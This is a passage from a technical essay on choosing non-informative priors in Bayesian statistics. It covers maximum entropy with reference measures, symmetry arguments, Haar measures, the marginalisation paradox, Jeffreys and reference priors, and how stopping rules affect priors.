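A 6 comes out three times as probable as a 1, although all we did was look at the sides as well as the top. We can fix this by giving the single result for a 1 a weight of 1/6 and dividing 1/6 among the three results for a 6. Relative entropy then returns the usual probabilities for the faces. But we chose the weights to get those probabilities, using what we know about the shape of a die.

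Besides the scientist's judgement, Kass and Wasserman mention the argument that the structure of a decision problem determines the right partition. This may work for a single decision. Someone deciding whether to listen for radio signals from Sirius may care only about whether there is life there. If they also have to decide whether to build a telescope to look for planets there, the second decision suggests a different partition, and the two partitions give them different probabilities for life. To be consistent, they have to use one set of weights for both decisions, and neither decision determines those weights.

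### Problems that come with a grid

The best reply to the circularity charge is that some problems, including Jaynes's own crystal example, already contain the discrete points from which he took his limit. The impurity atom can sit only at sites a fixed distance apart, so the limiting density of the sites, m, is uniform in position. Jaynes used this when he replaced sums over sites with integrals, an approximation that works when the sites are close together compared with the period of cos(kx). A physicist who worked with the square of the position instead would also have to transform the density of sites, and would get the same probabilities. If the crystal were compressed at one end, the sites there would be closer together and m would be higher, which anyone with suitable equipment could check.

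The lattice determines the list of cases, but it does not follow that they should have equal weight. They should not, for example, if impurities settled more easily near the surface. Physicists can investigate this too by studying the crystal.

Statistical mechanics, the field for which Jaynes first proposed the principle, has a richer example. The exact state of a gas consists of the position and momentum of every particle, and the space of all such states is called phase space. In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann postulated that the probability of a macroscopic condition, such as a given distribution of gas between two halves of a box, is proportional to the volume of phase space compatible with it. This amounts to choosing an m uniform in positions and momenta. The choice has a physical motive, since the laws of motion carry any region of phase space into another region of the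 same volume.

Phase space settles a question much like the one about the cubes. A particle's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its momentum, so a prior cannot be uniform in both. The phase-space measure is uniform in momentum. Quantum mechanics supports this choice, because a particle confined to a narrow tube of fixed length can have only certain momenta along it, and these form an evenly spaced grid. The corresponding energies are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on times the lowest, so the gaps between them widen as the energy rises.

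The choice of the measure m changes predictions that can be tested. Suppose we know only the average energy that gas atoms have from their motion along one direction. With m uniform in momentum, maximum entropy predicts that about 25 per cent of the atoms have less than a tenth of this average. With m uniform in energy, it predicts 9.5 per cent. Real gases at ordinary temperatures agree with the first figure.

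Experiments can also show that a reference measure is wrong. Jaynes recounts that the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs maximised entropy over continuous phase volume and got incorrect heat capacities, because energies come in discrete levels. For a vibrating atom whose levels lie 5kT apart, where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and kT is the typical thermal energy, the continuous measure predicts an average energy of kT. Giving equal weight to the discrete levels instead predicts only 0.034 kT above the lowest level. When the levels are 0.1 kT apart, the discrete prediction rises to 0.95 kT, close to the continuous one. Jaynes regarded Gibbs's failure as one of the principle's most useful results, since it hinted at quantum theory. He described the levels as a constraint that Gibbs did not know about, but one can equally say that Gibbs used the wrong reference measure m.

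This success is a problem for anyone who wants m to express ignorance, because m works in physics by being right about the world. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), a set of critical notes that the statistician Cosma Shalizi last updated in July 2025, explains why with a theorem about large samples. Suppose we draw many large samples from some distribution and keep only those with a certain average. Nearly all the samples we keep will have frequencies close to those that maximise the relative entropy, with m equal to the distribution we drew from. If that distribution is uniform, the ordinary maximum-entropy answer is correct. Shalizi concludes that maximum entropy is a shortcut for probability calculations under special circumstances, and rejects it as a general logic of inference.

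Dice illustrate the condition. If someone throws a fair die many thousands of times, and repeats this until a long run happens to average 4.5, about 35 per cent of the throws in that run will be sixes, as the maximum-entropy distribution with uniform m predicts. A loaded die that shows a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time produces long runs that average 4.5 without any selection, and half their throws are sixes. Someone who knows only the average, and not which die produced it, cannot use entropy to choose m.

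The reply from physical grids therefore shows that m need not be arbitrary. Where there are lattice sites or quantum states to count, the limiting density of discrete points describes something real, and the method is not circular because m comes from physics rather than from the prior we hoped to find. But most parameters for which statisticians want non-informative priors have no such grid. The chance of heads, for example, has no smallest step. Recording it to three decimal places creates a grid, but that grid is uniform in whichever coordinate we choose to record. The usual computer format for decimal numbers also creates a grid, with roughly as many values between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1, but this spacing is not evidence about a coin.

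Counting atoms does not settle the dispute about the iron cubes, even though the atoms form a real grid. Counting the layers of atoms along an edge gives equal steps in side, while counting all the atoms in a cube gives equal steps in volume. We cannot learn from either count how the factory sets its machines. For the cubes, as for the coin, the facts that fix m have to come from something other than a grid, such as the symmetries of the problem or the way the parameter governs the data.

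## The case for letting symmetry fix the measure

The statement of a problem may mention an unknown length without saying whether we measure it in centimetres or inches, or from which end of the bench. Jaynes argued in 1968 that such omissions are informative, because the prior should not depend on a detail that the problem leaves out. In some problems this requirement determines the reference measure m, and maximum entropy can then take account of whatever else we know.

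### Indifference between problems

Jaynes supplemented entropy with the principle that people with the same prior information in two problems should assign the same prior probabilities in both. He admitted that this might look too trivial to be useful. It becomes useful when a change of variables turns one problem into another about which we have the same prior information.

This is different from asking for a prior whose formula stays the same in every parameterisation. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had partly achieved that with the prior 1/σ for any positive parameter σ, which keeps the same formula, up to a constant factor, if we switch to σ² or σ³. But no formula stays the same under every change of parameter. Jaynes therefore distinguished a prior's form, which is its formula, from its content, which is the probability it gives to each set of possibilities. The rule for transforming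 densities already preserves content. Anna and Ben disagreed about the iron cubes because they had applied the same form, the uniform one, to two different parameters. So we need to find out which parameter a given form belongs to.

We compare events when we use the principle of indifference, but Jaynes thought that intuition often fails at this, so he compared whole problems instead. If nothing in the statement of a problem fixes the unit of length, the problem is the same in centimetres as in inches, and we can check this by reading the statement. He used the same reasoning for lines drawn at random across a circle. The changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one form its transformation group.

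### Location, scale and rate

Suppose that measurements x scatter around an unknown centre μ with an unknown spread σ, and that we know the shape h of the scatter, for example a bell curve. The density of x is then h((x − μ)/σ)/σ. Statisticians call μ a location parameter and σ a scale parameter. Jaynes considered the change

μ′ = μ + b, σ′ = aσ, x′ − μ′ = a(x − μ),

where a is any positive number and b any number. Since (x − μ)/σ keeps its value, the sampling model for x′ has the same form as the one for x. Anyone to whom the new problem looked different would have to know something about the location or the scale already. Someone who knows nothing about either should therefore use the same function f as the prior in both problems.

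The two priors must also agree in content, because they describe the same quantities. The change stretches small areas in the plane of μ and σ by the factor a, so the new density is the old one divided by a. Together, the two requirements give

f(μ, σ) = a f(μ + b, aσ)

for every a and b. With a = 1, this means that f is the same for all μ. With a = 1/σ, it means that f is proportional to 1/σ. The measure is therefore uniform in μ and in the logarithm of σ, and gives the range from 1 to 10 the same weight as the range from 10 to 100.

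His second example is a rate λ, such as the average number of radioactive decays per unit time. The probability of n events in a time t is e^(−λt)(λt)ⁿ/n!. Two observers have clocks that run at different speeds, so t = qt′. The expected number of events is the same for both, so λ′ = qλ. If neither knows anything about the time scale, they must use the same prior density f, which must satisfy f(λ) = q f(qλ). The solution is proportional to 1/λ. The average waiting time τ = 1/λ then has a prior proportional to 1/τ, so we no longer have to choose between a prior that is uniform in the rate and one that is uniform in the waiting time.

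These derivations also changed the justification for Jeffreys's rule. Jeffreys had applied the prior 1/σ to parameters because they were positive, but Jaynes required them to be scale parameters. He showed that being positive is not enough by writing a location parameter μ as α − 1/α, where α runs from zero to infinity. The prior that is uniform in μ has density 1 + 1/α² in α, which approaches 1 for large α, whereas 1/α falls to zero.

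### The chance of success

A coin's chance of heads has no unit and no movable zero, so Jaynes needed a different kind of change. He imagined a large population whose members have read conflicting newspapers and hold different probabilities θ for the success of some experiment. The density f(θ) describes how their opinions are spread. Everyone then receives the same piece of evidence, which is a times as probable if the experiment will succeed as if it will fail. By Bayes' theorem, a person who held θ now holds

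θ′ = aθ/(1 − θ + aθ).

For a = 2, someone at 0.2 moves to 0.33, someone at 0.5 to 0.67 and someone at 0.9 to 0.95. Jaynes called the population totally confused if the number of people in any given range of opinion is the same after everybody has moved.

We can find f most easily from the odds, θ/(1 − θ). The evidence multiplies everyone's odds by a, which is a change of scale, so the prior for the odds must be 1 divided by the odds. Equivalently, it is uniform in the logarithm of the odds. The derivative of that logarithm with respect to θ is 1/[θ(1 − θ)], and therefore

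f(θ) ∝ 1/[θ(1 − θ)].

Under Jaynes's prior, 1/[θ(1 − θ)], the posterior mean after r successes in n trials is r/n, the observed frequency, provided there is at least one success and one failure. Laplace's uniform prior gives (r + 1)/(n + 2). Jaynes thought his own result was closer to how scientists reason. A chemist who sees one small sample of an unlabelled compound dissolve will conclude that the rest is soluble too, but Laplace's rule gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving. Under Jaynes's prior, one success leaves infinite weight next to θ = 1, which he regarded as the chemist's inference in mathematical form.

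Observing one success and one failure multiplies the prior 1/[θ(1 − θ)] by θ(1 − θ), which makes it uniform. Jaynes therefore conceded that Laplace's uniform prior is appropriate for someone who knows that both success and failure are physically possible, while 1/[θ(1 − θ)] describes an earlier state in which even that is in doubt. Since everyone knows that a coin can land either way, under his theory the uniform prior is appropriate for ordinary coins.

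This concession does not follow from the symmetry argument. Knowing that both results are possible excludes only θ = 0 and θ = 1, and removing two points from a density leaves the rest of it unchanged. Seeing one result of each kind tells us more, because it also counts against values of θ close to 0 or 1.

The derivation has a weakness that the other two lack. A change of unit alters the measurements and the parameters together and leaves the sampling model unchanged. But in the newspaper story the number of successes stays the same while θ changes, so the probability of the data changes too. Podobnik and Živko object that counting experiments have no continuous group that leaves the sampling distribution invariant, because counts are whole numbers. Jaynes's group acts on people's opinions about a trial, and he had to assume that readers of conflicting newspapers would all give the new evidence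 the same strength a.

### A scale between 1 and 100

Suppose that we know only that a scale parameter σ lies between 1 and 100. Symmetry gives the measure 1/σ, and maximum entropy returns it as the prior, cut off at the two limits:

p(σ) = 1/(σ ln 100).

If σ lies between 1 and 100, the symmetry measure gives a probability of ln 10/ln 100, or 1/2, that σ is below 10. A prior uniform in σ gives 9/99, or 1/11. If we describe the spread by the variance σ², which lies between 1 and 10,000, the symmetry measure still gives 1/2, but a prior uniform in the variance gives 1/101.

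We can then add further information by maximising entropy. If we learn that such scales average 5, the prior becomes proportional to (1/σ)e^(−0.099σ), and the chance that σ is below 10 rises to 0.88. We need symmetry to choose 1/σ as the starting measure and entropy to update it with the average.

Without the limits, 1/σ is improper. Jaynes had two answers. The first was that complete ignorance of scale is an idealisation, since no real problem stays the same when stretched from the size of an atom to that of a galaxy, but the argument still holds over the range in which we are ignorant. He preferred the second, which was that 1/σ is a "pre-prior" that supplies the measure entropy needs and does not represent anyone's actual state of knowledge.

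The result then depends heavily on the limits. If σ could be as large as 1,000, the chance that it is below 10 would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. For the iron cubes, the measure 1/s for the side becomes 1/v for the volume, so Anna and Ben would agree. If sides range from 1 millimetre to 2 centimetres, both give probability 0.77 to a side below 1 centimetre. But the original puzzle allows sides of any size down to zero, where 1/s has infinite weight. To get a probability, they would need the size of the smallest cube, which the puzzle does not give.

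### Problems with too little symmetry

A group determines the prior only if it is large enough. Jaynes explained that it usually needs as many adjustable quantities as the model has parameters. If we are ignorant of the scale of the measurements but not of their location, only rescaling gives an equivalent problem, and the prior is k(μ)/σ, where the function k is arbitrary.

A discrete group, which has no adjustable quantity, determines even less. Swapping heads and tails replaces θ by 1 − θ, and every prior that is symmetric about 1/2 passes the test, including both Laplace's and 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. Another example comes from *Ignorance pdfs*, a teaching text that asks about the prior for a straight line y = c + kx. We could equally well write x as a function of y, which turns the intercept c into −c/k and the slope k into 1/k. Equating the probabilities gives

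f(c, k) = |k|⁻³ f(−c/k, 1/k).

Both (1 + k²)^(−3/2) and |k|^(−3/2) solve this equation. The first is about 2.8 times as high at a slope of 0.01 as at a slope of 1, and the second is 1,000 times as high. Requiring the same prior after any shift or rotation of the axes would select the first. This requirement makes sense for lines drawn on paper, but not if x is a time and y is a temperature.

Jaynes restricted his method to problems whose statement suggests a definite group, and hoped that people would learn to formulate more problems that way.

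### Left and right measures

Even the standard example of location and scale is open to dispute. If we convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a mean of 20 becomes 1.8 × 20 + 32 = 68 and a standard deviation of 5 becomes 9. In general, a change of unit and zero turns μ into aμ + b and σ into aσ. Jaynes's change, however, turns μ into μ + b, which would give a mean of 52. Podobnik and Živko object that he gave up the original reason for requiring invariance, since his formulas no longer describe a simultaneous shift and rescaling. His transformed value x′ also depends on μ, so someone who does not know μ could not apply the change to actual data.

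The ordinary change of units stretches small areas in the plane of μ and σ by a² instead of a. The argument from equivalent problems then gives

f(μ, σ) = a² f(aμ + b, aσ),

whose solution is 1/σ². Podobnik and Živko reject this prior as well, because it conflicts with the one for known μ. If only σ is unknown, rescaling the distances from μ gives 1/σ. If we start with 1/σ² for both parameters and then learn μ, we are left with 1/σ² for σ. They see this as a reason to give up non-informative priors, but most Bayesians use 1/σ.

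Group theory explains where the two answers come from. Multiplying by σ and adding μ turns a reference member of the model, with centre 0 and spread 1, into the member with centre μ and spread σ. A change of units after this step gives (aμ + b, aσ). A change before it, which amounts to choosing a different reference member, gives (μ + bσ, aσ). The measure 1/σ², called the left Haar measure, is invariant under changes made afterwards, and 1/σ, the right Haar measure, is invariant under changes made beforehand. "Left" and "right" refer to the side on which we write the additional change.

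Kass and Wasserman note that the argument from equivalent problems leads to the left measure, but that statisticians generally prefer the right one for several reasons. Cesareo Villegas argued that the choice of reference member is arbitrary and should not affect the prior, which requires the right measure. In decision problems with the same symmetry, the right measure also gives the best decision rule among those that respect the symmetry.

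Another argument for the prior 1/σ is that its posterior probabilities match long-run frequencies. Take two measurements with normally distributed errors. Each is equally likely to fall above or below μ, so μ lies between them in half of all repetitions. With the prior 1/σ, the posterior probability that μ lies between them is also exactly 1/2, whatever the two values are. With 1/σ², it is 0.71. Kass and Wasserman report that this agreement holds generally for the right Haar measure. It is a good reason to use 1/σ, but it comes from how the sampling model behaves in repeated experiments, not from ignorance of the unit.

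The symmetry argument also reaches a stronger conclusion than its premise supports. Multiplying an improper prior by a constant changes no posterior, so two people in equivalent problems need only proportional priors, not equal ones. Kass and Wasserman point out that far more priors meet this weaker condition. For a scale parameter σ, every power of σ meets it, including the uniform prior, and for a location parameter θ, every function e^(cθ) does. Suppose we use the prior e^θ and measure θ once, getting x, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The posterior is centred on x + 1 wherever we put the zero of the scale, so the prior respects the symmetry but gives a result nobody would want.

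Wallstrom explains how the statistician Mervyn Stone excluded this prior. We can approximate e^θ by a proper prior, such as a normal distribution with mean 10,000 and standard deviation 100. If the measurement is x = 0, the proper prior gives a posterior centred on 0.9999, close to x + 1. But under the proper prior we expect x to be near 10,000, and for x = 10,000 the posterior is centred on 10,000 rather than 10,001. Choosing a larger mean and spread does not help, because the two posteriors agree only where the data will almost never fall. Stone required the approximation to be good on average over the data that the proper prior predicts. A posterior that meets this condition is called a probability limit. For models with a transformation group, he proved that only the right Haar measure can meet it, and only if the group is amenable, which is a technical condition. The groups of shifts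 and rescalings are amenable, so his theorem selects the uniform prior for a location and 1/σ for location and scale together.

But the right measure also has a defect, which Kass and Wasserman illustrate with the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If measurements x follow a Cauchy distribution with centre μ and spread σ, their reciprocals 1/x also follow one, with different values of μ and σ. If we apply the right Haar measure to the reciprocals and translate the result back, we get 1/[σ(μ² + σ²)] instead of 1/σ. The prior now depends on whether we record x or 1/x, much as maximum entropy depended on whether we described cubes by side or by volume. The left measure 1/σ² avoids this problem because the same procedure leaves it unchanged.

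### The marginalisation paradox

In 1972 Stone and Philip Dawid discovered that, with improper priors, two calculations that both look correct can disagree. Suppose two radioactive atoms decay after times X and Y, measured on the same clock of unknown speed. Their decay rates are θφ and φ, so the second kind of atom lives θ times as long on average as the first. We want to know θ, which is either 1 or 4 with equal probability. The rate φ matters only because it depends on the clock's speed.

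David uses only the ratio z = Y/X, which is the same on every clock. Its density is θ/(θ + z)². If z = 2, this is 1/9 for both values of θ, so he still gives each probability 1/2. Clara uses both times and a uniform prior for φ. Integrating over φ gives her a likelihood for θ proportional to θ/(θ + z)³, so she gives θ = 4 a probability of 1/3. Her answer depends on the two times only through z, so she seems to have used the same evidence as David. Yet no prior for θ would let David match her answer for every z, because her additional factor 1/(θ + z) cannot be split into a function of θ and a function of z.

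If Clara had used a proper prior for φ and her answer had still depended only on z, she could have averaged over everything in the data except z without changing her answer, and she and David would have agreed. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) shows that this step fails under her uniform prior because the total weight of any range of z is infinite, so we cannot go from a conclusion that depends on X and z to the same conclusion given z alone. Wallstrom (2003), in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, also argued that the reasoning behind one of the two calculations does not apply, and that no inconsistency follows.

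Stone, Dawid and Zidek, who found the problem, reply in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology* that David starts from z and never needs the faulty step. They blame Clara's prior, and offer to bet against anyone who uses her posterior. They also replace the uniform prior with a proper one proportional to e^(−cφ), which becomes flatter as c gets smaller. Clara's posterior is a good approximation only when X is much larger than c. But a smaller c makes high decay rates more probable and X correspondingly smaller, so the typical size of X/c stays the same and the approximation does not improve.

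Clara and David agree if they use the prior 1/φ, which Jaynes derived for a rate when the time scale is unknown. So in this example the paradox counts against the uniform prior and in favour of choosing a prior by symmetry.

A second example from 1972 is harder for him. The data are measurements from a normal distribution, and we want the ratio μ/σ. With the prior 1/σ, Clara's posterior depends on the data only through r, the sum of the measurements divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. The distribution of r depends only on μ/σ, so David can try to work from r alone. To match Clara on two measurements, he would have to give a ratio of 1 about 0.41 times the prior weight of a ratio of −1 if r = 1, but 2.45 times the weight if r = −1. A prior cannot depend on the data, so they disagree. They would agree with 1/σ², provided David's prior is uniform in the ratio. The conflict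 here therefore comes from 1/σ, the measure that does better in the other tests.

Podobnik and Živko also arrive at the factor 1/σ, though they do not regard it as a probability distribution. They defend Clara, arguing that David discards information when he reduces the measurements to r and so naturally reaches a different answer. In their simulations, intervals calculated by Clara's method contained the true ratio as often as predicted. That supports her answer, though it remains odd that the discarded information matters when her own posterior depends only on r.

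Probability limits give a more systematic answer. Wallstrom showed that if a posterior for all the parameters is a probability limit, then so is the posterior it implies for any one of them, even though there may be no prior for that parameter alone that produces it. By this standard, Clara is correct about μ/σ, because her prior is the right Haar measure, but wrong about the atoms, because her uniform prior for φ is not. In the second example, David wrongly assumes that some prior for the ratio must reproduce the correct answer.

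The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley went further. He decided in 1973 that improper priors must be abandoned, because the rules of probability strictly require every prior to be proper. *On Bayes’ theorem for improper mixtures* (2011) agrees with him about the rules but notes that calculations with improper priors often give sensible results. If Lindley is right, 1/σ cannot be used as a prior in its own right, but it can still serve as a measure for maximum entropy when we know limits for σ, as in the example from 1 to 100.

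How much Jaynes's programme can achieve depends on how often suitable limits exist. Wallstrom finds that they exist for shifts and rescalings, which cover the most common uses of improper priors. They apparently do not exist for models with many correlated measurements, where the natural group consists of all invertible linear transformations. Kass and Wasserman report a related failure in the multivariate analysis of variance, a standard method for comparing groups on several measurements at once. The right Haar prior there is incoherent, meaning that someone who bets according to its posterior can face a set of bets with an expected loss whatever the true parameters are.

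## The case for letting the sampling model fix the measure

Transformation groups fix a measure only when a problem has enough symmetry, and coin tossing has very little. But whenever we intend to learn from data, we have a sampling model. In 1946 Jeffreys proposed a general rule that takes the measure from this model. The rule gives equal weight to steps in θ that are equally easy to detect in the data, whichever parameterisation we use.

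### Fisher information

Suppose we toss a coin 1,000 times. If the chance of heads is 0.50 we expect 500 heads, and if it is 0.51 we expect 510. The count typically differs from its expected value by about 16, so we can hardly tell these two chances apart. The chances 0.01 and 0.02 also differ by 0.01, but for them we expect 10 and 20 heads. The typical deviations are only about 3 and 4, so we can usually tell these chances apart with the same number of tosses.

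Fisher information turns this into a formula. It measures how strongly the log probability of the data responds to a small change in θ:

I(θ) = E[(d ln p(x|θ)/dθ)²],

where E is the average over the data x that θ produces. For one toss, the derivative is 1/θ if the coin lands heads, which has probability θ, and −1/(1 − θ) if it lands tails. Therefore

I(θ) = θ/θ² + (1 − θ)/(1 − θ)² = 1/[θ(1 − θ)].

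The Fisher information about the chance of heads from one toss is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin with a 0.01 chance of heads. Information adds across independent tosses, so n tosses give n times as much.

Now let λ be another coordinate for the same model. The data have the same probability under either label, so the chain rule gives

d ln p/dθ = (d ln p/dλ)(dλ/dθ).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the data, we get

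I(θ) = I(λ)(dλ/dθ)², and therefore √I(θ) = √I(λ) |dλ/dθ|.

This is the rule that densities obey, so the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to √I(θ), is the same distribution whether we calculate it from θ or from λ. The Duke University notes describe it as a uniform prior in a geometry where the distance between two parameter values is the distance between the distributions they give the data.

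Anna and Ben can now agree about the iron cubes, provided they specify how they will measure them. If they use a ruler whose errors are normal with the same standard deviation σ for every cube, then I(s) = 1/σ² is constant and Anna's prior is uniform in the side. Ben works in volumes and gets √I(v) = 1/(3σv^(2/3)). This normalises to 1/(6v^(2/3)), which is Anna's prior expressed in terms of volume, so both give probability 1/2 to a side below 1 centimetre. If they instead measure volume by water displacement, with normal errors of constant standard deviation, both get a prior uniform in volume, and the probability is 1/8. In van Fraassen's original puzzle nobody measures anything, so there is no sampling model and the rule cannot be applied.

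### The arcsine scale

With a single parameter, we can always find a coordinate in which Fisher information is constant. Define

φ = ∫ √I(θ) dθ.

Then dφ/dθ = √I(θ), and the rule above gives I(φ) = 1 everywhere. The Jeffreys prior is uniform in φ. For the coin, the integral is 2 arcsin√θ, so the prior is uniform in arcsin√θ. Written for θ itself, it is

f(θ) = 1/[π√(θ(1 − θ))].

On the arcsine scale, the interval from 0 to 0.01 is about as long as the interval from 0.40 to 0.50, and the prior gives each a probability of 0.064.

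Podobnik and Živko asked which parameterisation is distinguished, and why. The one with constant Fisher information is a definite answer. Any two coordinates with this property differ only in their unit and zero, so a prior that is uniform in one is uniform in the other. The coordinate is the parameter itself for a location parameter and ln σ for a scale parameter σ, so in these cases the rule agrees with the argument from symmetry.

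For a coin, the Jeffreys prior differs from both Laplace's prior, which is uniform in the chance of heads, and Jaynes's, which is uniform in the log odds. After r heads in n tosses, it gives a posterior mean of (r + ½)/(n + 1). Wolpert notes in *Statistical Inference* that this posterior lies halfway between the posteriors from the other two priors. It is proper after any number of heads and tails, including none, whereas Jaynes's prior gives an improper posterior until both have occurred.

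The calculation does not explain why probability should follow detectability. A coin is not more likely to be heavily biased because a heavy bias would be easy to notice. Jeffreys had shown that the rule is invariant, but Kass and Wasserman mention other invariant rules, so invariance alone cannot justify choosing this one.

### Several parameters

With several parameters, Fisher information becomes a matrix I. Its entry in row i and column j is the average of the product of the derivatives of ln p with respect to θᵢ and θⱼ. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to √det I, which again transforms as a density.

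With more than one parameter, however, there is usually no parameterisation that makes the Fisher information matrix constant. The matrix defines distances between neighbouring parameter values, and in two dimensions these distances generally describe a curved surface. A curved line can be straightened without stretching it, but a curved surface cannot be flattened without distorting distances, which is why no flat map of the Earth shows them all correctly. For normally distributed measurements with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the squared distance between neighbouring values is (dμ² + 2dσ²)/σ². This surface is curved everywhere, so no pair of coordinates makes the matrix constant. Many pairs make its determinant constant, and a prior that is uniform in one such pair is uniform in all of them. For example, a prior that is uniform in u and v is also uniform in u and v + u². The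 rule therefore still selects a single prior, but that prior gives equal weight to equal volumes and no longer to equally detectable steps in each parameter.

For one normal measurement the determinant is 2/σ⁴, so the rule gives the prior 1/σ², which is also the left Haar measure. Jeffreys rejected this prior, and Kass and Wasserman explain why. If we extend the rule to several groups with different means and a common σ, our uncertainty about each mean doesn't grow with the number of means to estimate. Given the same group average and pooled variance from 30 measurements, we would be as uncertain about that group's mean with ten unknown means as with one. But estimating the other nine should use up some of the data's information about σ.

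He therefore judged μ and σ to be independent and applied the rule to each with the other held fixed. That gives a uniform prior for μ and 1/σ for σ, and their product is the usual prior, 1/σ. But the modified rule lacks the invariance that made the original attractive. If we describe the same model by σ and the ratio φ = μ/σ, the rule gives a uniform prior for φ with σ fixed, and 1/σ for σ with φ fixed. Converting their product back to μ and σ divides it by σ, which gives 1/σ² again. Jeffreys could reply that μ is a location parameter and μ/σ is not. That is a good reason to treat μ separately, but it is based on symmetry rather than Fisher information.

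### Choosing the prior that lets the data teach most

Bernardo reached the same measure from a different starting point in 1979. Dennis Lindley had proposed in 1956 to measure what an experiment can be expected to teach us by how far it moves the posterior from the prior:

E = ∫ p(x) ∫ f(θ|x) ln [f(θ|x)/f(θ)] dθ dx.

The inner integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior after a result x. The outer integral averages this over all results, weighted by the probabilities p(x) that the prior predicts. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, credit E to Shannon as well as Lindley. Engineers know it as mutual information. If we already know θ well, few results can change our beliefs much, so E is small. Bernardo's reference prior maximises E in the limit of infinitely many repetitions of the experiment.

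E is the differential entropy of the prior minus the average differential entropy of the posterior. A change of coordinate adds the same amount to both terms, so E stays the same even though the entropy of the prior changes. The same cancellation occurs in Shannon's comparison of a signal before and after it is received.

If θ has finitely many possible values and the data can distinguish them, enough repetitions reveal the true one. The posterior entropy falls to zero, so E becomes the Shannon entropy of the prior. The reference prior is therefore the maximum-entropy prior, as *Reference Analysis* proves, and the details of the sampling model do not matter.

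A continuous parameter needs more care, because pinning down a real number takes infinitely much information. After n observations from a well-behaved model with d parameters, the posterior is close to a normal distribution whose covariance matrix is the inverse of nI(θ). The entropy of that distribution is

(d/2) ln(2πe/n) − ln √det I(θ).

We average this over θ and subtract it from the entropy of the prior, which gives

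E ≈ (d/2) ln(n/2πe) + ∫ f(θ) ln [√det I(θ)/f(θ)] dθ.

The first term grows with n but is the same for every prior, like the ln n that Jaynes dropped when he took the limit of discrete points. The second term is a relative entropy with √det I as the reference measure. Relative entropy is greatest when the prior is proportional to the reference measure, so the Jeffreys prior maximises it. Berger and colleagues attribute the precise conditions for this result to Clarke and Barron. Ghosal extended the expansion to models whose number of parameters grows slowly with the sample size.

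Deriving the measure from the sampling model seems to me the best answer to the charge of circularity. Jaynes's formula contained a function m that someone had to supply. Here √det I takes the place of m, and it comes from calculating how much we can learn from the data.

It also gives Jaynes's discrete points a meaning. Measured in standard deviations, the range of the coin's θ has length π√n, so with 10,000 tosses we can distinguish roughly 314 chances of heads, evenly spaced on the arcsine scale. They form a grid, as a particle's quantum states do, but the grid is determined by the experiment rather than the coin. We can then use entropy to include further information, as before. *Reference Analysis* shows that if we know the average values of some functions of θ, the reference prior is the unrestricted one multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of those functions, as in Jaynes's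 method. For a location parameter with a known mean and variance, this gives a normal distribution.

The Jeffreys prior also does well in repeated use. Robert and Rousseau (2018) point out in *On Bayesian Data Analysis* that, for one parameter, it coincides with the reference prior and with the prior whose posterior intervals best match long-run frequencies. Berger (2004) describes in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* a psychiatrist who used Jeffreys priors for three unknown proportions to work out the probability of disease after a positive test. In simulations with 20 people in each of three samples, the 95 per cent intervals missed the true value on each side between 2.2 and 2.9 per cent of the time, close to the ideal 2.5. For a standard log-odds method, the figures ranged from 0.03 to 4.4 per cent.

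None of this requires us to maximise E. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) does almost the reverse, selecting priors by minimising total information, on the ground that reference priors ignore the uncertainty in the prior itself.

### One coin, two plans

Since the prior comes from the sampling model, it changes when the plan of the experiment changes. If we decide in advance to toss the coin n times, the Jeffreys prior is θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2). If we decide to toss until we have r heads, we expect to need r/θ tosses, each with information 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. The total is r/[θ²(1 − θ)], and the prior becomes

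θ^(−1)(1 − θ)^(−1/2).

This prior gives more weight to small chances of heads, because a coin that rarely lands heads now gets more tosses and we learn its chance more precisely.

Suppose two experimenters each see a coin land heads, tails, heads. One had planned to toss it three times, and the other had planned to stop at the second head. Both have a likelihood proportional to θ²(1 − θ), but the first gives heads a probability of 0.625 on the next toss and the second gives it 0.571. With 20 heads in 30 tosses, the last of them a head, the two probabilities are closer, at 0.661 and 0.656.

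The prior for a rate λ also depends on the experiment. If we count radioactive decays for a fixed time, the Fisher information about λ is proportional to 1/λ and the prior is 1/√λ. If we time a fixed number of decays, the prior is 1/λ. Jaynes derived 1/λ for the counting experiment from ignorance of the time scale, but 1/√λ also keeps its form, up to a constant factor, when we change the unit of time.

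These differences conflict with the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence an experiment provides about θ is in the likelihood of the data actually observed. Under this principle, an experimenter's private intention to stop at the second head should not affect what we learn about a coin from three tosses. The conflict is especially awkward for a Bayesian, since one of the usual arguments for using Bayes' theorem is that it obeys this principle.

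Bernardo replies in *Reference Analysis* that the principle applies after we have the data, whereas we derive a reference prior before we have them. He agrees that a person's beliefs about θ should not depend on the design. But he regards reference priors as conventions for scientific reporting, not descriptions of anyone's beliefs. They show what we could conclude if our prior information were minimal relative to what this experiment could provide. He recommends reporting the result beside the analyst's own posterior, possibly for several designs, to show how much the prior matters. Although he titled a 1997 paper *Noninformative Priors Do Not Exist*, he insists in it that any method for deriving such priors must give a proper posterior from the smallest adequate sample.

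Jeffreys had moved in the same direction. According to Kass and Wasserman, he first held that given data justify only one probability, but later compared priors to units of measurement. He wrote that in a different world the choice of prior would be a matter for "decision by the International Research Council".

I think the reply succeeds for a single report, but it has a cost when results accumulate. Suppose one laboratory tosses the coin n times and another tosses it until r heads appear. For the combined experiment, the two amounts of information add up and the prior is proportional to

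√(r + nθ) / [θ√(1 − θ)].

If we instead analyse the first laboratory's tosses with the prior for those tosses and then update on the second's, we never use this prior, and we reach a different posterior from the same data. Under Bayes' theorem, the order and grouping of the evidence normally make no difference to the posterior. Berger accepts something like this inconsistency when he describes objective Bayesian methods as the best way to communicate uncertainty in a specific scenario, though not necessarily coherent in general.

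### Which parameter is of interest

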